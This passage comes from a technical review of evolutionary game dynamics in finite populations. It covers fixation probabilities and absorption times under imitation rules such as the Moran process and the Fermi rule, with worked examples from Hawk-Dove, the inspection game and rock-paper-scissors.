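$$\frac{x(1-x)}{N}\left[\frac1N-2\left(x-\frac12\right)^2\right].$$

It is positive when x is within $1/\sqrt{2N}$ of one half and negative further out. With 100 players, the population tends to move away from the balance point when it has between about 43 and 57 hawks. With 10,000 players, the range is only 0.7 percentage points on either side of one half. Halving the selection strength w makes the range about 1.4 times as wide.

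Earlier studies averaged the movement over all starting points and concluded that it was outward in small populations and inward in large ones. Galla found that both directions occur in a population of any size, depending on its current state. Simulations with 50, 100 and 200 players confirmed this.

While the population remains mixed, it typically strays a distance of $1/\sqrt{2N}$. But moves in both directions are always possible, so a long enough run of outward steps eventually eliminates one strategy. Under the local update rule, a population in the ten-player game that starts with six hawks and four doves ends up all hawks with probability 0.87 and all doves with probability 0.13.

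### When the winner matches the replicator equation

The probability that hawks take over depends little on how many there are at the start. In the ten-player game, it is 0.80 with three hawks and 0.91 with eight. Wherever it starts, the population usually moves to an intermediate number of hawks first and only later becomes uniform.

*Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* uses this plateau to compare the Moran process with the replicator equation. In a large population, the two models count as compatible if the fixation probability depends only on which rest point the equation leads to. For a mixed rest point, the probability must also stay strictly between 0 and 1, so that either strategy can still take over.

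Dominance games meet this condition because the dominant strategy wins from almost every starting point. Coordination games, in which the winner changes abruptly at the balance point, also meet it. But games with a stable mixture meet it only if the mixture is exactly half and half. Otherwise, the plateau moves to 0 or 1 as the population grows, and the fixation probability looks the same as in a dominance game.

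This happens because a population has to move against selection to leave the stable mixture. If the mixture is one third hawks, that third must switch for the population to become all doves, whereas the other two thirds must switch for it to become all hawks. The larger shift is so much less likely in a large population that it almost always ends up all doves.

The effect appears even in small groups. The table gives the probability that hawks take over under the Fermi rule at strength 1 when the prize is 1. The population starts at the balance point, rounded down to a whole number of hawks.

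| Loss from injury | Stable share of hawks in a large population | 10 players | 40 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.29 | 0.0003 |

Compatibility here concerns only which strategy eventually takes over. A population can stay near a stable mixture of one third hawks for a very long time, as the replicator equation predicts, even though it will almost certainly end up all doves.

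### A limit on cooperation

The differences between these rules matter less when one strategy always earns more. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) studied games in which every defector earns more than every cooperator in any mixed population. They proved that if players also occasionally switch at random, equally often to either action, the long-run average share of cooperators is at most one half under both the Moran process and the Fermi rule. This limit holds even when players have different resources and payoffs.

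The limit holds even when cooperation benefits the cooperator. Suppose four players can each contribute 1 to a common pool, which multiplies contributions by six and divides the total equally. Each contribution returns 1.5 to every player, so contributing gains a player 0.5. But a player who doesn't contribute receives the same returns without paying, so they earn 1 more than a contributor. Players who compare themselves with others copy the non-contributors, although each would gain by contributing.

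Foster and colleagues call rules of this kind "purely extrinsic" because players look only at what others earn. In calculations for groups of two to eight players with unequal contributions, cooperation never exceeded one half under either the Moran process or the Fermi rule. Under the Fermi rule, the multiplier had no effect because everyone receives the same share of the pool, which cancels out of every payoff difference. Cooperation could exceed one half when players compared their payoff with what they would earn after switching, or with a fixed target.

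Strict proportional imitation doesn't quite fit the definition of a purely extrinsic rule, which requires the chance of switching to an action to rise strictly with the payoff of at least one player who already uses it. Under strict proportional imitation, this chance stays at zero as long as that player earns less than the focal player. However, the proof needs only the weaker condition that the chance never falls when the payoff rises, and strict proportional imitation meets it. The rule also meets the theorem's requirement of neutrality at equal payoffs, because nobody copies anyone in that case.

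Under strict imitation, if defectors always earn more, copying can turn cooperators into defectors but never the reverse. New cooperators arise only through random switches, which are equally likely in either direction, so cooperators can't make up more than half of the population on average.

### Copying the highest earner

Under another rule, one player at each step adopts the strategy of the highest earner in the whole population. Unlike in strict proportional imitation, the size of the payoff difference doesn't matter, and the player needs to know who earns the most instead of comparing payoffs with just one other person.

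If everyone has the same payoffs and compares averages, the highest earners are the players of the strategy with the higher average. The number of stag hunters then moves in the same direction as under strict proportional imitation, but faster.

The rules can lead to different outcomes when players have different payoffs, because a strategy that works well for one player may work badly for another who copies it. Fu and Ramazi give an example with 100 players of four types, three with Snowdrift payoffs and one with coordination payoffs. All runs started from the same state, with 35 cooperators, and differed only in the order in which players updated. In one run the population settled permanently, while in others the number of cooperators kept moving between 37 and 63.

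A range of 26 players is far larger than the one-player range in Hawk-Dove under strict proportional imitation. Fu and Ramazi proved that such fluctuations can occur only if some players have anti-coordination payoffs. If everyone has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, or everyone has coordination payoffs, the population always settles, even if the exact payoffs differ from player to player.

As the population grows, these fluctuations shrink to zero as a share of it. To prove this, *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* uses a differential inclusion instead of the usual differential equation, because the direction of change can reverse abruptly when the highest earner changes. The differential inclusion allows a range of rates of change at such points, and the paper shows that every solution settles at a rest point. The number of players who keep switching could still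 grow, but only more slowly than the population.

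## How long does a population take to be absorbed?

The time to absorption depends mainly on the kind of game. If one strategy dominates, or if each strategy does better when common, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population size. If the game has a stable mixture, as Hawk-Dove does, the time usually grows exponentially with the population size, provided the population can leave the mixture at all. With 100 players, absorption can then take billions of generations. A generation is N update steps, where N is the population size, so each player gets one chance to switch per generation on average.

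### Moving in one direction

Under strict proportional imitation with average payoffs and one update at a time, the population never moves backwards. It passes through each state once and waits there until someone succeeds in copying. If this happens with probability $T^+(k)$ per step, the average wait is $1/T^+(k)$ steps. Galla therefore gets the expected time from n to a higher absorbing state m by adding up the waits:

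$$\tau=\sum_{k=n}^{m-1}\frac{1}{T^+(k)}.$$

Suppose that strategy A always earns more than B by the same amount, and let s be that amount divided by $\Delta$. Then $T^+(k)=s\,k(N-k)/[N(N-1)]$, and the time for a single A player to take over is

$$\frac{N-1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(\frac1k+\frac1{N-k}\right)=\frac{2(N-1)}{s}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{N-1}\right)$$

steps, or about $2\ln N/s$ generations. If s = 0.1, A needs about 150 generations to take over a population of 1,000 and 290 to take over a population of a million.

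Much of this time passes while one strategy is rare. The first switch takes 1/s generations on average, because someone has to pick the only A player as a model. The last switch takes just as long, because the only remaining B player has to get a turn. In the population of 1,000, A takes 53 generations to grow from one player to 100, but only 44 to go from 100 to 900.

In Hawk-Dove, the population slows down for another reason. The table shows ten players going from one hawk to six hawks and four doves, where they stop. It uses $\Delta=1$, as Galla does.

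| Hawks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dove picks a hawk as model | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Payoff gap | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Average wait in steps | 18.0 | 12.7 | 12.9 | 16.9 | 32.4 |

The total is 93 steps, or 9.3 generations, and the last switch takes more than a third of it. As the population nears the balance point, the payoff gap shrinks, and so does the chance of copying. Even so, the total grows only logarithmically with N, reaching 25 generations with 100 players and 39 with 1,000. Galla's times are about twice as long because Galla's version of the rule halves every copying probability.

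The population of ten stag and hare hunters also changes slowly near its balance point of 7.75 stag hunters. If eight hunt stag, the other two take 21 generations on average to join them, because stag hunters earn only slightly more. If seven hunt stag, all seven switch to hare within nine generations on average.

### When everyone updates at once

*On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, by Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, proves that a well-mixed population becomes uniform in order log N generations in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Harmony game. The result assumes that all players update together and that the population starts with a given share of each strategy. The exception is a Stag Hunt that starts exactly at its balance point, where nobody ever switches.

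The proof follows the players who still use the losing strategy. Let $\theta$ be the winning strategy's share at the start, and let $\varphi$ be a lower bound on the chance that a player copies a winner they have picked as a model. Each remaining loser then switches with probability at least $\varphi\theta$ per generation, so their expected number shrinks by at least that fraction every time. After

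$$\frac{1}{\varphi\theta}\,\ln\frac{N(1-\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

generations, the expected number of losers is at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that any remain can't be larger than that. With 1,000 players, half of them winners at the start, and $\varphi=0.1$, the population is uniform after 216 generations with probability at least 99%.

In Snowdrift, by contrast, the population quickly comes within slightly more than $\sqrt N$ players of its balance point. If the balance point is a whole number, the population soon lands on it exactly and stays there. Otherwise, the theorem's only bound on the time to become uniform is $N^{O(N)}$, or N raised to a power proportional to N.

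If one player updates at a time, a population can avoid absorption forever. Eleven-player Hawk-Dove, for example, alternates endlessly between six and seven hawks. If everyone updates together, each of the five doves in the six-hawk state switches independently with probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The chance that all five switch in the same generation is about 1 in 41 million. If they do, only hawks remain and the population is absorbed.

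The population can also overshoot the balance point by a few players, which widens the payoff gap and makes a larger jump the other way more likely. If we include these routes, the eleven players take about 75 million generations on average to become uniform. They almost always end up all hawks, because eliminating the hawks from the seven-hawk state would take seven simultaneous switches instead of five.

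A large population is much more likely to be absorbed through a series of growing overshoots than through a single jump from the balance point. The absorption time therefore grows exponentially with N, which is slower than the $N^{O(N)}$ upper bound.

Cooper and colleagues also simulated 100 players for 10,000 generations, and the Snowdrift populations were still mixed at the end. One of their examples uses the payoffs of Galla's Hawk-Dove game with 1/2 added to each. In that example, the share of cooperators, who correspond to doves, was close to the predicted 49%.

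Earlier experimental studies have been criticized for having "wrongly concluded" that cooperators and defectors can coexist indefinitely. This criticism is right for simultaneous updating, except when the balance point is a whole number. But if the same players update one at a time, the two types do coexist forever.

### When the population can move both ways

Under the Moran process, the local update rule and the Fermi rule, the number of A players can rise or fall from any mixed state, so a population may visit the same state many times. Let $t_n$ be the expected number of steps until it becomes uniform. Looking one step ahead gives

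$$t_n=1+T^-(n)\,t_{n-1}+\left[1-T^-(n)-T^+(n)\right]t_n+T^+(n)\,t_{n+1},$$

with $t_0=t_N=0$. Traulsen and Hauert solve this in the same way as the equation for the fixation probability. For a single A player, the result is

$$t_1=\phi_1\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\frac{1+\gamma_{n+1}+\gamma_{n+1}\gamma_{n+2}+\dots+\gamma_{n+1}\gamma_{n+2}\cdots\gamma_{N-1}}{T^+(n)},$$

where $\gamma_n$ is again the ratio of falls to rises and the last numerator is simply 1. If falls are impossible, every $\gamma$ is zero and $\phi_1$ is 1. Every numerator is then 1, which leaves Galla's sum of waits.

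This is the unconditional time, averaged over all runs, whether A dies out or takes over. The conditional time is averaged only over the runs in which A takes over, and its formula has $\phi_n$ inside the sum instead of $\phi_1$ in front.

The unconditional time, which averages over both extinction and takeover, can be much shorter than the conditional time, which averages only over takeovers. If a population of 100 players starts with a single newcomer, follows the Fermi rule, and payoffs have no effect, the unconditional time is about 10 generations and the conditional time is 198. The newcomer's strategy dies out in 99 cases out of 100, usually soon, whereas a takeover requires a long random walk across the whole population.

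Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, proved that in any given game, a lone A player that takes over the population needs the same average time as a lone B player that takes over, even if one of them succeeds far more often.

Reversing a takeover shows why. Any path from one A player to N − 1 crosses from each number of A players to the next exactly once more than it crosses back, so reversing the path changes its probability by the same factor, however long it is. Takeovers of any given length therefore make up the same share of takeovers in both directions, which makes the whole distribution of times the same, as well as the average. The argument requires that the number of A players can both rise and fall at every mixed state, which is not true of strict proportional imitation with average payoffs.

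### How weak selection changes the time

Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, calculated how a small effect of payoffs changes these times. They wrote the payoff gap as $D(n)=un+v$, a straight line with slope u. With $H_{N-1}$ for the sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{N-1}$, the times under the Fermi rule at a small strength w are

$$t_1\approx 2N H_{N-1}+w\,v\,N\,(N-1-H_{N-1}),$$

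$$t_1^A\approx 2N(N-1)-w\,u\,N(N-1)\,\frac{N^2+N-6}{18}.$$

The unconditional time depends on the game only through v, which in a large population is close to b − d, the advantage of a rare A player. Most newcomers die out while still rare, so an early advantage lengthens the average time to absorption by helping them persist.

The conditional time depends only on u, which is positive if A's advantage grows as A spreads. The example games have different signs:

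- In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, u is zero. Weak selection makes a takeover by defectors more likely but, to this order, no faster.
- In the Stag Hunt, u is positive. A lone stag hunter rarely takes over, but the successful takeovers are faster than they would be by chance alone.
- In Hawk-Dove, u is negative, so takeovers are slower.

Weak selection can slow takeovers by a dominant strategy whose advantage is largest when it is rare. Stronger selection speeds these takeovers up again.

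These approximations hold only while w is at most about 1/N. The Moran process gives formulas with the same dependence on u and v, but its times without selection are half as long. In *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, Huang, Chen and Wang (2018) extended the results to a wide range of smooth copying and fitness functions and found that the choice of function only rescales the selection strength.

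Absorption times differ much more between games when selection is stronger. Antal and Scheuring found that in large populations following the Moran process, takeovers are fast when at least one uniform state is stable and exponentially slow when only a mixture is stable. In dominance and coordination games, the conditional time is of order N ln N steps, or ln N generations, the same order as a takeover under strict proportional imitation.

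### Why a stable mixture lasts so long

The table compares three versions of Galla's Hawk-Dove game, all with $\Delta=1$ and one update at a time. The first row gives the time to go from a single hawk to the balance point, after which the population stops changing. The other rows give the time to go from the balance point to a uniform population.

| Average time in generations | 10 players | 20 players | 50 players | 100 players |
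|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict imitation, average payoffs: to reach the mixture | 9 | 14 | 20 | 25 |
| Local update rule: to become uniform | 28 | 270 | 370,000 | 120 billion |
| Strict imitation, single encounters: to become uniform | 87 | 6,100 | 14 billion | about $10^{21}$ |

The population becomes uniform only after an improbable run of steps against selection. The probability of such a run is roughly a product of ratios below 1, one for each player who has to switch. The number of ratios is proportional to N, so the product shrinks exponentially as N grows. Under the local update rule, adding ten players multiplies the absorption time by about 13.

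Absorption is even slower under strict imitation with single encounters, because the last doves are especially hard to eliminate. In a population of 100, the last dove is 49 times as likely to gain an imitator as to switch, compared with about three times under the local update rule.

Mobilia and Assaf (2009), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, turned this reasoning into formulas for the Moran process. Before absorption, the population settles into a quasi-stationary distribution, in which the relative probabilities of the mixed states stay the same while their total probability slowly falls. Absorption happens only when the last player of a strategy switches. Its rate is therefore the probability that either strategy has only one player left, multiplied by the chance that this player switches.

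If selection is fairly weak but still much stronger than 1/N, the expected waits for a takeover by A and by B grow approximately as

$$\sqrt N\,\exp\!\left[\frac{Nw\,(a-c)^2}{2(c-a+b-d)}\right]\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt N\,\exp\!\left[\frac{Nw\,(b-d)^2}{2(c-a+b-d)}\right].$$

The takeover with the shorter average wait usually happens first. In Galla's game, the exponent is Nw/8 for both takeovers. If the loss from injury is 3 instead of 2, the exponent is Nw/3 for hawks and Nw/12 for doves. With 1,000 players and w = 0.1, a takeover by doves is tens of billions of times as likely as one by hawks.

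Absorption depends on very rare events, so these calculations need care. The diffusion approximation, a common shortcut, treats the number of players as continuous and the random movement around the balance point as normally distributed. Mobilia and Assaf found that its errors become exponentially large unless w is well below $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 players.

The absorption time also grows exponentially with the strength of selection. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* shows that it becomes infinite in the limit of infinitely strong selection.

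### What an observer would see

Suppose each player under the local update rule reconsiders their strategy once a day. A group of 20 hawks and doves stays mixed for about nine months on average, a group of 50 for about a thousand years, and a group of 100 for more than 300 million years. The group of 100 will end up all hawks with probability 0.9, but this will take too long for anyone to observe.

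An observer would see the metastable state, in which the population stays near the balance point for a very long time without being absorbed. With 100 players, the number of hawks averages about 51 and is between 44 and 58 about 70% of the time. Under strict proportional imitation with average payoffs, the observer would see exactly 51 hawks every day. Hawks and doves therefore coexist under both rules, and the visible difference is whether the number of hawks keeps changing.

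The average absorption time can also be a poor guide to how long a single population will last, because the times vary widely. Once a population has settled near the mixture, its chance of being absorbed in the next generation no longer depends on how long it has lasted or how many hawks it started with, so the times follow an exponential distribution. Among many populations of 50 players, one in ten would be absorbed within about 39,000 generations, and another one in ten would still be mixed after 840,000.

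The metastable state matters less when selection is very weak. Under the Moran process with 100 players and w = 0.01, the exponent Nw/8 is only 0.125, so selection does little to maintain the mixture. The population then becomes uniform in roughly the time it would take by chance alone, about 70 generations from an even split.

Both strategies also persist for a while in some games without a stable mixture, but for much less time. In the game between liars and their targets in *When Less is More*, the average time to fixation grows only in proportion to the population size.

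Whether absorption matters in practice also depends on how often new strategies appear. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) considers strategies on either side of a game's equilibrium. If two strategies are on the same side, one takes over in a time proportional to the population scale K, while two on opposite sides form a metastable pair that coexists for a time exponential in K. When new strategies arrive at intervals between these two timescales, selection eliminates the weaker of two strategies on the same side before the next arrival, but a metastable pair persists. At most three strategies are then present at once.

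## What happens with two populations or three cyclic strategies?

In the games discussed so far, the replicator equation leads to a resting point. In other games it never settles, because the spread of each strategy helps the strategy that beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, paper does better as more players choose rock, then scissors does better as paper spreads, and then rock does better as scissors spreads.

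In the simplest of these games, the equation's solutions are closed orbits, so the population passes through the same series of states and returns exactly to where it started. If chance moves a finite population off its orbit, nothing pulls it back, and it continues on another one. These displacements add up until the population reaches an edge, where a strategy disappears. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) showed in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* that two of three cyclic species die out in this way, although the equations for an infinite population predict that all three coexist.

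### The inspection game

Ishikawa and Fontanari study a population of citizens who may commit a crime and a population of inspectors who may check on them. Each cell gives the citizen's payoff and then the inspector's.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizen commits a crime** | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| **Citizen obeys the law** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

A criminal gains g but receives a penalty p > g if caught. An inspector incurs a cost k for each inspection and earns a reward r > k for catching a criminal. Crime is therefore profitable only if nobody is inspecting, and inspecting is profitable only if there is a crime to find.

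If a share x of citizens commit crimes and a share y of inspectors inspect, crime earns g − py on average and inspecting earns rx − k. Both payoffs are zero at the game's only equilibrium, x = k/r and y = g/p. The crime rate k/r does not depend on the penalty p. With r = 4, k = 1 and g = 5, it is 25% whether the penalty is 20 or 100. The higher penalty only reduces the share of inspectors who inspect, from 25% to 5%.

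Players follow strict proportional imitation and compare payoffs from single encounters. At each step, a random citizen meets a random inspector, and then another citizen meets another inspector. The first citizen may copy the second, and the first inspector may copy the second. Both populations divide payoff differences by the same number, the largest gain that any player could make by switching:

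$$\Delta=\max(g,\;p-g,\;k,\;r-k).$$

With N citizens and M inspectors, and $\alpha=M/N$, the replicator equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{x(1-x)(g-py)}{\Delta},\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\frac{y(1-y)(rx-k)}{\alpha\Delta}.$$

The $\alpha$ appears because one citizen and one inspector update at each step. If there are ten times as many citizens as inspectors, each inspector gets ten times as many chances to switch as each citizen.

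These equations keep the quantity

$$k\ln x+(r-k)\ln(1-x)+\alpha\big[g\ln y+(p-g)\ln(1-y)\big]$$

constant, so each solution is a closed orbit around the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari also call these orbits limit cycles, but a limit cycle attracts nearby solutions and these orbits do not.

The penalty doesn't affect the average crime rate along an orbit either. $\ln[y/(1-y)]$ changes at the rate $(rx-k)/(\alpha\Delta)$ and returns to its original value after one circuit. The average of $rx-k$ must therefore be zero, so the average crime rate is $k/r$.

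### The edge that comes first decides the outcome

With finite populations, the game has four absorbing states, one for each combination of a uniform citizen population and a uniform inspector population, and it is certain to reach one of them. While both populations are mixed, a law-abiding citizen can always copy a criminal who has escaped inspection, so one population can always become uniform. Once that happens, the other population can move in only one direction, until it too is uniform.

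| First population to become uniform | What follows | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| All inspectors inspect | Every criminal is caught | No crime, all inspect |
| No inspectors inspect | Crime always pays | All crime, no inspections |
| No citizens commit crimes | Inspecting only costs money | No crime, no inspections |
| All citizens commit crimes | Inspecting always pays | All crime, all inspect |

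Crime can therefore disappear in two ways. The last criminal may switch while some inspectors still inspect, or all inspectors may start inspecting, after which crime dies out.

### How the penalty affects the outcome

Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors with r = 4 and k = 1. Half the citizens started as criminals and half the inspectors started by inspecting. They ran each setting 100,000 times.

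For a fixed gain from crime, crime almost always died out if the penalty was very high or barely exceeded the gain. It was most likely to take over at intermediate penalties. The result depended on the size of the penalty as well as its ratio to the gain. When the penalty was only 10, reducing the gain to a small fraction of the penalty did not suppress crime effectively.

The orbits explain this pattern. The table uses a gain of 5 and gives the lowest numbers that the replicator equation predicts from the same starting point.

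| Penalty | Fewest criminals among 1,000 citizens | Fewest inspecting among 100 inspectors | Fewest not inspecting among 100 inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 57 | 17 | far below 1 |
| 20 | 57 | 2 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.4 | far below 1 | 47 |

With a penalty of 100, a caught criminal who observes a law-abiding citizen always switches, because the gain p − g is the largest possible and equals $\Delta$. Inspectors rarely switch, because their gains are at most 3 and the rule divides them by $\Delta = 95$. The number of criminals falls below one before inspectors give up inspecting, so crime usually disappears.

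With a penalty of 20, inspectors react sooner. Once crime becomes rare, most of them stop inspecting while dozens of criminals remain. At the lowest point, only about two are still inspecting, so a small random fluctuation eliminates inspection and crime takes over.

With a penalty of 5.25, punishment barely outweighs the gain, so caught criminals switch only 5% of the time when they observe a law-abiding citizen. Crime stays common long enough for all inspectors to start inspecting. After that, crime slowly dies out.

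A low gain from crime is not enough, because with a penalty of 10 the number of criminals along the orbits never falls below about 35, however small the gain.

In a population large enough to stay on its orbit, a higher penalty raises the peak crime rate, from 56% of citizens with a penalty of 20 to 92% with a penalty of 100. Ishikawa and Fontanari therefore note that raising the penalty is the worst policy for limiting that peak.

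### When inspectors are very few

If there are far fewer inspectors than citizens, the inspectors all adopt the same strategy before the crime rate has changed much. The starting crime rate then determines the outcome, and neither the penalty nor the gain from crime matters.

With r = 4 and k = 1, a lower crime rate at the start can lead to more crime in the end, because inspectors gain on average from inspecting only if more than 25% of citizens commit crimes. If half of citizens commit crimes at the start, all inspectors soon inspect and crime dies out. If only 10% do, all inspectors soon stop inspecting, and then every citizen turns to crime.

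Ishikawa and Fontanari confirmed this in simulations with 1,000 citizens, different numbers of inspectors and starting crime rates from 10% to 80%. The starting rate made almost no difference unless there were few inspectors. With as few as two, chance affected the results too much for the explanation to apply fully.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The benefit of a very high penalty depends heavily on the shared $\Delta$. Raising the penalty from 20 to 100 makes inspectors copy each other about six times less often, although it does not change their own payoffs. Schlag's argument for proportional imitation does not justify this slowdown, because the best copying rate depends only on the range of payoffs a player could receive.

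Suppose instead that each population divides payoff differences by its own largest gain from switching. With a gain from crime of 5 and a penalty of 100, the largest gain is 95 for citizens and 3 for inspectors, so inspectors would switch about 32 times as often as before. On the new orbit, the number of criminals would fall to about 65 instead of 0.4. Unless chance had already led every inspector to inspect, the population would next approach the edge where nobody inspects, and crime would probably take over. The result for very light penalties is more robust, since $\Delta$ is then only 5 and separate scaling makes inspectors 1.7 times as fast.

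The benefit of a high penalty also depends on where the population starts. With a penalty of 100, the equilibrium inspection rate is 5%, but the simulations begin at 50%. If the population started at equilibrium, only five of the 100 inspectors would be inspecting. All five could easily stop inspecting by chance, and then all citizens would become criminals.

All four final states also last only if nobody tries a missing strategy. If there is no crime and everyone inspects, an inspector who stops avoids the cost of inspecting, and others copy them. Once nobody inspects, a single criminal is never caught, and crime spreads. Inspecting then becomes worthwhile again, and once everyone inspects, crime no longer is. Rare mutations could therefore take the two populations through all four states repeatedly, so the simulations measure which state the populations reach first, not which one they would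 stay in.

Mutations must be rare for uniform states to dominate. For example, in a Moran process without selection, a population of 100 with two strategies spends most of its time near uniform states if the mutation rate is below 1/102, and is usually mixed above that rate (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2006, *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*).

These results qualify the claim that finite populations resolve the paradox. The penalty can affect which absorbing state the populations reach, but its effect depends on which population adapts faster and where they start.

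### Rock-paper-scissors under strict proportional imitation

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets −s, and both get 0 if they tie. The replicator equation has a resting point where a third of the players use each strategy. If s is below 1, the population spirals towards this equal mix. If s is above 1, it spirals away. If s is 1, the game is zero-sum and the population follows closed orbits.

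*Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (Claussen and Traulsen, 2008) explains the role of s intuitively. When the penalty for losing is large, avoiding losses matters most, which favors playing the same strategy as the majority. When the penalty is small, occasional wins matter more, which helps rare strategies survive.

Galla studied the game under strict proportional imitation with average payoffs. At the equal mix, all players earn the same, so nobody switches and the state is absorbing for every s. But in simulations, populations reached this state only when s was below 1. When s was 1 or more, all players always ended up using the same strategy.

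The payoffs one switch away from the equal mix show why. Suppose rock has one player too many and paper one too few. The average payoff of paper minus that of rock is

$$\pi_P-\pi_R=\frac{1-s}{N-1}.$$

The gap is the same for any other pair of strategies. If s is below 1, the rarer strategy earns more, so a player may switch back to it and produce the equal mix. If s is 1, the two strategies earn the same and that switch cannot happen. If s is above 1, only the reverse switch is possible. The equal mix is then still absorbing, but a population can be in it only if it started there.

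Even with s below 1, chance can take a population to an edge first, where one strategy has disappeared. The strategy that the lost one beats then takes over. If scissors disappears, for example, paper wins because it always earns more than rock.

Galla found that in large populations, the probability of ending at a uniform state from a random start falls in proportion to 1/N. This is probably because the number of possible states grows with the square of N, while the number near an edge grows only in proportion to N, so most random starts are too far from any edge for chance to eliminate a strategy before the population reaches the equal mix. The average time to reach the equal mix grew only logarithmically with N.

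### If the population cannot divide equally

An equal mix of the three strategies is possible only if N is divisible by three. Galla used population sizes such as 99 and 999. With 100 players, no mixed state is absorbing, because the three average payoffs are equal only when all three strategies have the same number of players.

In Hawk-Dove, a population that cannot stop at its balance point alternates between two mixed states forever. Rock-paper-scissors is different. If rock is the most common strategy in a mixed population with unequal numbers, a scissors player can always copy a strategy that earns more and is at least as common as scissors. That strategy is paper if paper is at least as common as scissors, and rock otherwise.

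Each such switch makes the numbers more unequal. Enough of them in a row eliminate a strategy, and the population then becomes uniform. The same argument applies whichever strategy is most common. A population of 100 is therefore certain to become uniform eventually, but a population of 99 can stop permanently at 33 players of each strategy.

This difference may be impossible to observe. When s is well below 1, the population of 100 should stay within a few players of an equal split for an extremely long time. Near the equal split, payoff gaps are small, so players rarely switch and random movement is weak. To become uniform, the population would need a long series of switches against the pull back towards the equal split.

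### Rock-paper-scissors under the other rules

Under the Moran, local update and Fermi rules, the equal mix is not absorbing, and the population always ends up with a single strategy. In *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, Schütt and Claussen (2010) simulated all three rules to measure how long it takes for one of the strategies to disappear. They averaged 1,000 runs for each setting.

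| Loser's loss | Average time until the first extinction |
|---|---|
| s = 1 | about 0.54N generations |
| s < 1 | grows exponentially with N |
| s > 1 | shorter than when s = 1 |

When s = 1, the average time until the population loses a strategy is the same under all three rules and does not depend on selection strength, because selection moves the population along its orbit and only chance moves it from one orbit to another. This time is about 54 generations for a population of 100 and about 540 for a population of 1,000. A mixture of 100 hawks and doves lasts far longer under the local update rule.

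Claussen and Traulsen calculated when the pull towards the equal mix outweighs chance. They used the product of the three shares, which is 1/27 at the equal mix and zero at the edges. Along a closed orbit it stays constant. In a finite population without selection, it falls by $1/(20N^2)$ per step, averaged over all starting points. Under the local update rule, its average change is

$$-\frac{1}{20N^2}+\frac{w(1-s)}{420N},$$

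where w multiplies the payoff difference directly. The second term shrinks more slowly as N grows, so it is larger when

$$N>\frac{21}{w(1-s)}.$$

With w = 0.5 and s = 0.8, this critical size is 210. Smaller populations move towards the edges on average, while larger ones move towards the equal mix. A linear approximation to the Moran process has a critical size about twice as large, because its selection is half as strong.

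This change of direction is called drift reversal. As in Hawk-Dove, the average hides differences between states. Galla found that under the local update rule with s = 0.5, a population of 99 tends to move outward near the equal mix and inward near the edges.

Biological examples suggest that both kinds of game exist. Claussen and Traulsen describe a lizard species with three male mating strategies whose measured payoffs favor coexistence. Males with large territories lose to sneakers, sneakers lose to males who guard a smaller territory, and those males lose to males with large territories. For these payoffs, the critical population size is at least 20. Experiments with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, however, point to payoffs that make the mixture unstable, and two strains soon died out in well-mixed cultures.

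### Why the Moran process differs with two populations

In the zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors, all three rival rules give the same extinction time. With two populations, the choice of rule matters more.

The standard two-population example is matching pennies, which biologists also call the Battle of the Sexes. Economists use that name for a coordination game instead. In the biological version, males are faithful or philandering, and females are coy or fast. Coy females do better when most males are philanderers, which makes faithful males more successful. Fast females then do better because they avoid a long courtship, and this helps philanderers again. In the simplest version, one player gets 1 from each encounter and the other gets −1.

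The standard replicator equation gives closed orbits around an even split in both populations, while the adjusted equation, the large-population limit of the Moran process, leads inward to that split. Traulsen and colleagues found a matching difference in finite populations. Populations of every size moved outward on average under the local update rule, but under the Moran process small populations moved outward and large ones inward.

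Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, explained why by tracking the product of the four strategy shares, two in each population. Under any rule where the net flow between strategies is a smooth function of the payoff difference, selection among males and selection among females have opposite effects on this product, which cancel on average. For the local update rule, only random movement remains. With N players in each population, it reduces the product by $1/(18N^2)$ per step, regardless of selection strength.

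Under the Moran process, selection in each population also depends on that population's average fitness. When males do well on average, females do badly, so selection slows down among males and speeds up among females. These changes in speed prevent the two effects from canceling and pull the populations inward. When selection is weak, the product changes on average by

$$-\frac{1}{18N^2}+\frac{w^2}{450N},$$

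which is positive when N is above $25/w^2$. With w = 0.3, that is about 280 players in each population. In rock-paper-scissors, all players share one average fitness, so dividing by it changes only the speed at which the population moves.

Under strict proportional imitation with average payoffs, the net flow is exactly proportional to the payoff difference, so the effects of selection cancel, as they do under the local update rule. Claussen's calculation gives an average fall of $1/(48N^2)$ per step at the fastest copying rate. Random movement is weaker than under the local update rule because players switch less often, but it still carries the populations outward.

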